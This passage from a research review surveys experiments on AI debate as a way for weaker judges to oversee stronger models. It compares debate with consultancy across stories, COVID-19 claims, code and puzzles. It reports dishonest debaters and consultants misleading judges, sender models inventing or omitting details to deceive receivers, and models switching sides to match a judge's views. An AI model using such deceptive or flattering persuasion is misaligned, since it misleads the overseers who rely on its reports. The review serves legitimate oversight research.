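The protocols in the last section narrow a dispute to one small judgement and rely on the judge to get it right. Only experiments can show whether people do. Researchers who run them have to make sure the judge knows less than the debaters, and most early experiments did this by using a story that only the debaters had read.

### Short debates about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the simplest version of debate, in which each side makes one argument and neither replies. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. Each argument could be up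 to 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could open the story but did not have time to read all of it. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had both sides' quotations, and in a third they had the arguments as well. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story.

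The results depended slightly on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Some had fooled readers in a hurry, some were the ones that readers of the whole story considered most tempting, and some met both criteria.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
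| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it a little in every row, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. This fits the distinction between verifiable evidence and cheap talk, because judges could check a quotation with one click but had little time to check an argument. Ten extra words also made an argument about 1.2 percentage points more likely to win, although right and wrong arguments did not differ significantly in length. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

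One possible explanation was that the writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, where ten writers added rebuttals to the existing arguments. The 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group, and they had five minutes for each judgement. They could also abstain, which was worthwhile under one scoring rule if they were less than 60 percent sure, and under a stricter rule if they were less than 75 percent sure.

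| Scoring rule and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule, story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% rule, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% rule, story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% rule, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments and rebuttals made no statistically significant difference under either rule. With 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of a benefit. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10, and rated those for right answers higher than those for wrong ones.

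One of the questions shows why a rebuttal may not be enough. The correct answer was that an alien ship's main concern was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it was delivering them to bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. The dishonest writer replied that masters who want their captives unharmed probably are bounty hunters, and called the honest argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' bad intentions.

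### Debates over a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the judge see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They compared debate with consultancy, with both people and AI systems making the arguments.

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| AI systems | 80% | 78% |

With human debaters, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, ten points more often than after a consultancy. A gap that large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The highest accuracy that Michael and colleagues thought possible was 92.5 percent. Judges differed a lot in skill, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. Confidence was only a partial guide to accuracy, since judges who were at least 95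 percent sure after a human debate were still wrong 12 percent of the time.

With AI debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues give two reasons why these results differed from those with human debaters. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent in human debates. The AI consultants were also much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, so the 80 percent accuracy of AI consultancy may be due more to their lack of skill at deception than to the method.

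AI debaters did better a year later. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again used QuALITY stories that the judges could not see, and let AI debaters support their arguments with quotations checked against the text. Their 21 human judges, selected for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, were up to 88 percent accurate. Letting the judges take part in the exchange made no significant difference.

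Khan and colleagues measured judges' accuracy in consultancy separately for consultants with right and wrong answers, then averaged the two. Judges did about as well as in debates when the consultant had the right answer, but their accuracy varied widely from judge to judge when the consultant had the wrong one. In debates, the opponent probably helped mainly by protecting judges who would otherwise have believed a false argument.

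Weaker AI models also benefited from debate when they acted as judges. They could not know the answers in advance, so without help they would have been mostly guessing.

Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues optimised the debaters for persuasiveness, even though persuasion also works for lies. In the terms of the minimal debate, the gap between *t* and *f* grew, so the extra skill must have helped the debater with the true answer more. A plausible reason is that quotations were checked. Skill helps an honest debater find the decisive passage, but even a skilful dishonest debater can't quote a passage that isn't there. If this is the explanation, more persuasive debaters might not help when the judge has nothing to check.

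### Why the early results differ

The negative and positive results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and some well-chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two advocates are better than one when the judge doesn't have the story. Both results could hold if arguments add nothing to good quotations, but an opposing debater helps by supplying the quotations that a dishonest consultant leaves out.

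The experiments also differed in the length of the debates, the skill of the judges and the quality of the debaters. Some explanations can be ruled out as sufficient on their own:

- Hiding the story is not enough, because the AI debates in the 2023 experiment did no better than consultancy.
- A single round of rebuttals is not enough either, as the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues shows.
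- Careful selection of judges does not guarantee a benefit, since that experiment also used selected judges.

Judges also don't seem to need the chance to ask questions, given Khan and colleagues' result. More rounds may not matter much either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two when the debaters were trained to win.

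The best-supported explanation for debate's benefit is the quality of the evidence debaters give the judge. In the 2023 experiment, human debaters quoted more and repeated themselves less than AI debaters, and only the human debates made judges more accurate than consultancy did. But people and AI systems differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied only the quotations. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from quotations and how much from rebuttal.

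### Claims about COVID-19

Judges often have opinions about the questions that matter in practice, whereas they usually know nothing about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. The researchers used the AI model GPT-4o, and then their own judgement, to select claims that were plausible whether true or false and that people might judge by their existing beliefs.

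Rahman and colleagues used a survey of 650 Americans to choose 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges gave an answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. Each method had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
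|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

After the sessions, judges' accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges. Among sceptics, it was under five points and not statistically significant.

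Consultancy did badly because judges believed the consultant too readily. Across all the sessions, they ended up agreeing with it about 84 percent of the time when it was right and 63 percent of the time when it was wrong. The consultant had to defend whichever answer it received, and Elasky and colleagues object to this kind of baseline. The judges' own first answers are a better baseline, and debate improved on them by 6.9 points.

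Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges talked to a single consultant, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by always saying 50 percent.

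The comparison with consultancy is weakened because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. The debates took place after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first answers were only about two points more accurate, but careful readers may also benefit more from a debate. The 6.9-point gain over first answers avoids this problem, although some of it might have come from thinking about the claim for the length of a session, 11 minutes on average.

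Both debaters cited sources, but the judges had no access to them and so could not have relied on checked quotations. The researchers had deliberately supplied misleading sources as well as accurate ones, so a false claim could come with citations that looked as good as those for a true one. The judges did, however, get rebuttals. Two AI models that classified the persuasion strategies each detected the use of conflicting evidence in about 67 percent of debates, compared with 43 to 56 percent of consultancies.

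Arguments for the right answer may also have been more convincing in themselves. Consultants with the right answer persuaded 75 percent of the judges who had started out wrong, while consultants with the wrong answer persuaded 51 percent of those who had started out right. But the judges who started out right may have been harder to persuade because they knew something about the claim, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

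Rahman and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the human judges. When they told it to adopt the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, its accuracy rose to 77.3 percent, or 78.5 percent if the debaters also knew the persona. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy with every judge.

### Judges who start with a false belief

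*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar experiment on less familiar subjects. The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each, they paired ten true statements from reliable sources with made-up false ones of similar length and detail. No subject experts checked the statements.

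Each false statement also fits a false belief about the whole topic. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned them, and the false one is that it funded research but decided they weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false one.

Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general. The researchers wanted about half of them to be wrong, so where necessary they removed people at random from the larger group, right or wrong. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read one debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

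Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3 percent before they read anything to 57.6 percent afterward. The initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing because the false statements were designed to appeal to people with the false general belief, who made up almost half the group. Only 20 percent of the people with that belief chose correctly at first, compared with 62 percent of those with the true general belief.

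A baseline below 50 percent makes the improvement look larger. If the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, and that rise alone is more than half of the reported gain. But the debates did move people towards the truth, since 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. With only 92 people, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 percent, so it's not clear that they ended up better than a coin toss.

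In the consultancy condition, 41 of 80 people were right before the session and 39 afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, more than it did with debate. This group's initial accuracy was ten percentage points higher than the debate group's, partly because 48 of its members held the true general belief. Final accuracy was 57.6 percent with debate and 48.8 percent with consultancy, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have.

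Two more groups read debates before going on to discuss them. Their answers after the debate but before the discussion provide a further test.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, later a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
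| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Taken together, these groups started close to chance and improved by about 10 points rather than 16. The 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect. Talking to other people after the debates left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2 percent, but raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

Voting looked more useful. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65 percent. Voting is worth adding only when the debate has already made most judges more likely to be right than wrong, because a majority vote amplifies whichever tendency the judges have. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right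 65 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time.

These debaters had no source documents to quote, so judges had to rely on rebuttal and their own knowledge. In the debate about supersonic flights, one debater says that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reminding people of things they half knew. This benefit wouldn't extend to questions on which the judge has no relevant knowledge.

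Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question they had read about. This suggests that the debates changed readers' general beliefs, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

### The same debates with AI judges

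The researchers also gave the debates to eight AI models. Most of the models first received them without instructions about what to believe. These are the results for six of the eight.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
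| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the large drop for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the answers, probably from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a clever false argument could mislead them. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

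To imitate the human experiment, the researchers then instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate raised the overall accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 60 percent and that of GPT-4o from 54 to 61 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 instead moved further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to identify the correct side.

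Panels of AI judges had a similar problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. In panels of three copies that could disagree, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right (26 percent) than when they were wrong (18 percent). But discussing the debate raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, each with a different persona.

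The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow their arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability to learn much from it, and Gemma may be too weak to evaluate what it says. The human results don't easily fit this pattern, since the gap in ability on these topics was presumably largest between people and the debaters. People also differ from language models in much more than ability, and the experiment did not vary the gap within one kind of judge.

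## Experiments with AI judges

In most experiments on debate, the judge is another AI model, mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, includes 507 judgements by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. With an AI judge, researchers can test many kinds of question and choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. They can also show a finished debate to a different judge, or to the same judge with different instructions.

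Experiments with AI judges cannot show how people would respond to the same debates. A model's training data may already contain the answers, and developers train models mostly to answer questions rather than to weigh two sides. In the experiment just mentioned, debate made people more accurate but barely improved the accuracy of most AI judges. Results with AI judges still matter because developers use AI models to grade other models' answers during training.

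### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked that the quotations were genuine. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last task combined text and images, which everyone could see.

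The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but debate did not always improve on their direct answers.

| Judge | Debate compared with a direct answer, article hidden | Debate compared with a direct answer, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |
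| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, debate helped by giving the judge information it lacked, but every judge did even better when it read the article itself. Most of debate's advantage disappeared when nothing was hidden. On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answers did not differ significantly.

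Kenton and colleagues consider Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 the most informative judges for tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak for their arguments to help it much. The two most informative judges produced one improvement and one null result. The improvement is weak evidence, because a difference that large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time and the researchers made many comparisons.

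Most changes to the debates had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and having the debaters write four drafts and submit the most persuasive didn't help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly on the tasks with a hidden article, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues found on stories.

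Training could have biased these results in either direction. Developers had trained the debaters to be honest, so they may have argued the false side less well than a skilled liar would. But the judges had probably practiced answering questions far more than judging debates.

### Consultants who must defend a wrong answer

The consultants in this comparison had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. This imitates a worst case for training on human feedback, where the person giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who always sides with such a consultant is right only 50 percent of the time, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is probably easy to beat.

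Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy because assigning wrong answers adds errors that ordinary use would not produce, and debate then gets credit for removing them. Their debates differ from open consultancy only by adding a critic, which reads the same solution and decides for itself whether to agree.

Kenton and colleagues' results show how much this choice matters. They also separately analyzed the consultancies in which the model happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. These consultants were right on 88 percent of questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 percent of image questions. The researchers sorted the debates in the same way, following the debater who had the model's own answer. In this comparison, consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than debate on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions,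 the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and consultancy was better for the weaker judges.

But judges noticed the model's wrong answers much more often when it faced an opponent in a debate than in a consultancy. They were also somewhat more likely to reject its right answers. To illustrate with invented acceptance and rejection rates, suppose the model is right 84 percent of the time. With a consultant, the judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects 20 percent of wrong ones. With a debate, it accepts 85 percent of right answers and rejects 55 percent of wrong ones. Debate then lowers the judge's accuracy from 83 to 80 percent but catches nearly three times as many errors. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, debate could still be the better choice, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

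Assigned consultancy also shows how judges respond to deliberate lies, which open consultancy can't show because a model defending its own mistake isn't trying to deceive anyone. Judges were less accurate, though, when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one, probably because models make mistakes on harder questions.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

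Elasky and colleagues tested debate on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, and has to decide whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. They also used 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from examples and has to produce exactly the right grid.

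A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as the critic, and both spoke in two rounds. The table shows how often each model solved the problems by itself, and how much debate improved the weaker judge's macro-F1 compared with open consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, in points |
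|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two results are not, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

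Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5, however, rejected too many correct solutions when it judged without a critic. Showing it the solution and the critic's first message, rather than the solution alone, made it 33 points more likely to accept a correct solution, but also 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one.

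In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which the critic changed the verdict. The problem was to build a tree, a branching diagram with *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything below it. The proposed program treated a total as impossible only if it was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, for example, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which comes from putting two points directly below the third.

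Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The judge worked out the minimum itself, traced this input through the program, and rejected the program. It only had to check a small claim, much like the judge in the debate about prime numbers.

### Why the first message mattered most

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that ended after the critic's first message. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, these shorter debates were as accurate as full ones and led to the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On the code tasks, adding a second consultant made no significant difference for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's score by 5.6 points. The benefit of debate therefore came from an independent check of the solution, not just from more text or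 more computation.

To see what else affected the gain, the researchers replayed the Qwen3.5-122B debates to the same judge with simpler instructions and to a judge as strong as the debaters. These are the macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
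| Solution and its proposer's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Solution and critic's first message | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The scores with a critic are nearly the same in every column, so the gain depends almost entirely on the judge's score without one. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the solution itself. Surprisingly, removing this advice made the judge better at evaluating solutions without a critic, which halved debate's gain to 7.3 points. With the stronger judge, the gain was only 3.3 points, because the critic was mostly supplying an ability that the weaker judge lacked.

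### Checking a criticism or taking it as testimony

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting and summarising them.

The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at finding them, but two pairs gained nothing from debate, so this ability alone isn't enough. In those two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge at classifying solutions. It scored 0.7 points higher than Qwen3-4B in one and slightly lower than gpt-oss-20B in the other.

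For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed debates and consultancies in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded how often the judge had done its own check.

| Judge | Solution only | With the critic's first message |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

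The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking once a critic had spoken. In one debate, the critic correctly told gpt-oss-20B that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, replying with a table of checks in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for this case. The program had no such rule.

The two conditions fit all five pairs, but five is a small number, and each pair met either both conditions or neither. The experiment therefore can't show which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions on a small sample with known answers before relying on debate to grade a new kind of task.

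Where debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. The judge's checking becomes valuable when the critic can't be trusted, but these critics chose their own side and had no training in winning debates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak judge can use honest criticism, but much weaker evidence about whether the judge could resist a critic that was trying to mislead it.

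The method also depends on the solution and its justification being either both right or both wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong.

### When a little checking makes the judge worse

Judges may benefit from having something to check, but a small experiment in 2026 found that giving them more power to check can backfire. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated 106 questions about three imaginary continents. The debaters had descriptions of these places, but the judge did not. The judge could choose some of the debaters' factual claims and ask another copy of the model whether the description supported them. That copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

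| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this test covered only 39 debates.

The new mistakes had two main causes. The first was that the checker sometimes rejected a roughly correct honest claim over a detail. For example, a judge checked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the reply should have been "not addressed". The checker returned "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. Such mistakes accounted for about 60 percent of the larger judge's new errors.

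In other cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. When the checker confirmed it, the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. About 80 percent of the smaller judge's new errors happened this way.

These judges gave too much weight to the result of a single check, whereas a perfectly rational judge would have ignored any result that told it nothing useful. In protocols that narrow a dispute to one step, the final check settles the debate because the debaters have already agreed what follows from its result. Here, the judge could pick any claim to check, and the answer didn't necessarily depend on that claim.

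A better checker might have avoided many of the experiment's errors of the first kind. The larger judge was right 98 percent of the time even without any checks or any knowledge of the imaginary places, so the false answers may have been easy to recognise. The experiment also had no direct-answer baseline, so we can't tell how much the debates contributed.

### What senders do when some claims are checkable

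In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) studied limited checking on a larger scale, but with one speaker instead of two. In their game, a sender knows the details of something like a job application, an insurance claim or a used car, and a receiver tries to work them out. There are 12 or 24 details. Half of them can be checked, but the receiver gets only two to eight checks. Each check lowers the receiver's score, and being caught in a lie by a check lowers the sender's. Five AI models played both roles against one another.

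The researchers then varied what the receiver could verify, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the only sender and GPT-5 mini as the only receiver. With no checks and no penalty for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the true value of every detail the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing things but left out unfavourable details. The receiver's estimates were most accurate when it could see these true values, less accurate with limited checks, and least accurate with none.

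This is roughly what the theory of verifiable evidence predicts for a single speaker. The tournament did not test whether an opponent would have revealed the missing details. The receiver also became more suspicious as claims became harder to check, and suspicion can lead a receiver to reject true claims. In the main tournament, GPT-5 mini disbelieved true claims more often than any other receiver.

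Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill at persuading and skill at judging are largely opposed. Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge but one of the weakest persuaders, while Kimi K2 Thinking was a strong persuader and a poor judge. The pattern is tentative because it comes from only five models, and two of them don't fit it. Grok 4.1 Fast did fairly well in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

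Models also seem able to get better at using checks. Grok 4.1 Fast made good estimates as a receiver but spent too much on checking. When the researchers told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim, it spent up to 19 percent less without losing accuracy.

### A judge who expects selective evidence

Another 2026 experiment compared debate with a single advocate, which the 2018 test with handwritten digits had not done. It used pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The judge was a small neural network that could see only four of the 36 squares in each picture. In consultancy, one agent named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, that agent chose two squares and an opponent chose the other two. Both agents searched for the choices most likely to persuade the judge.

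The researchers first used a judge trained on random squares, as in 2018. In consultancy, where a lone advocate addresses the judge, the advocate's claims about the picture became less accurate as it searched harder, because it found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the judge. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across six sets of pictures. In debate, the first agent's claims stayed about as accurate however hard both sides searched. With the most thorough search, they were 5 to 23 points more accurate than in consultancy.

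However, debate was never more than three points better than averaging the judge's guesses over every possible choice of squares, with no advocates. The opponent seems to have protected the judge from misleading squares but done little to find informative ones.

The researchers then trained the judge on squares that the agents had actually chosen, and told it what the first agent claimed. On digits, the first agent's claim was now right 94.4 percent of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1 percent in debate. No version of debate was clearly better than consultancy on the other pictures either.

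This result fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that a sophisticated decision maker may not need competing advocates. The trained judge had learned how advocates choose their evidence and could allow for it. But the agents in this experiment only revealed parts of a picture, so the result doesn't show whether an opponent would help a trained judge follow a long argument.

The experiment also tested a rule that let the opponent name the same digit as the first agent. When the two agreed, neither gained anything by revealing useful squares. A judge who had to identify the digit from the squares alone was right only about 58 percent of the time, slightly less often than with random squares. The first agent's claim was still right about 90 percent of the time, so a debate can produce good answers without giving the judge good evidence for them.

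### Debaters who don't believe what they say

A debater may be wrong about whether the answer it defends is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* separates belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. The researchers asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common reply as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

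All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This is some support for the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, if telling the truth means saying what one believes. But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating. If AI models tend to have similar moral views, a debater defending its own belief would often also be defending the judge's.

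Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing what the models that wrote them believed. It rated the arguments a model made *against* its own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side. A judge who rewarded these qualities could therefore favour the less sincere debater. Since the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether either preference would make a judge more or less accurate.

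When a model was given a description of a judge who disagreed with its belief, it often chose to argue for the judge's view instead. Models rarely argued against their beliefs when the judge wasn't described. Letting debaters choose their own answers is therefore risky when the judge is biased.

Speaking second was a considerable advantage, which is a warning sign in Kovařík and Carey's model. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing except OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

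Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in accuracy whether debaters spoke in turn or at the same time. The two results are compatible. If the debater with the right answer speaks second half the time, an advantage for the second speaker will raise accuracy in some debates and lower it in others, so average accuracy may barely change.

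## Experiments in which models revise their answers after reading each other

In multi-agent discussion, no separate judge decides the answer. The best-known version, which Du and colleagues set out in 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, has four steps:

1. Several copies of a language model, called agents, answer the question separately and explain their reasoning.
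2. Each agent receives the other agents' responses along with its own. The prompt tells it to treat them as "additional advice" and give "an updated answer".
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
4. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer.

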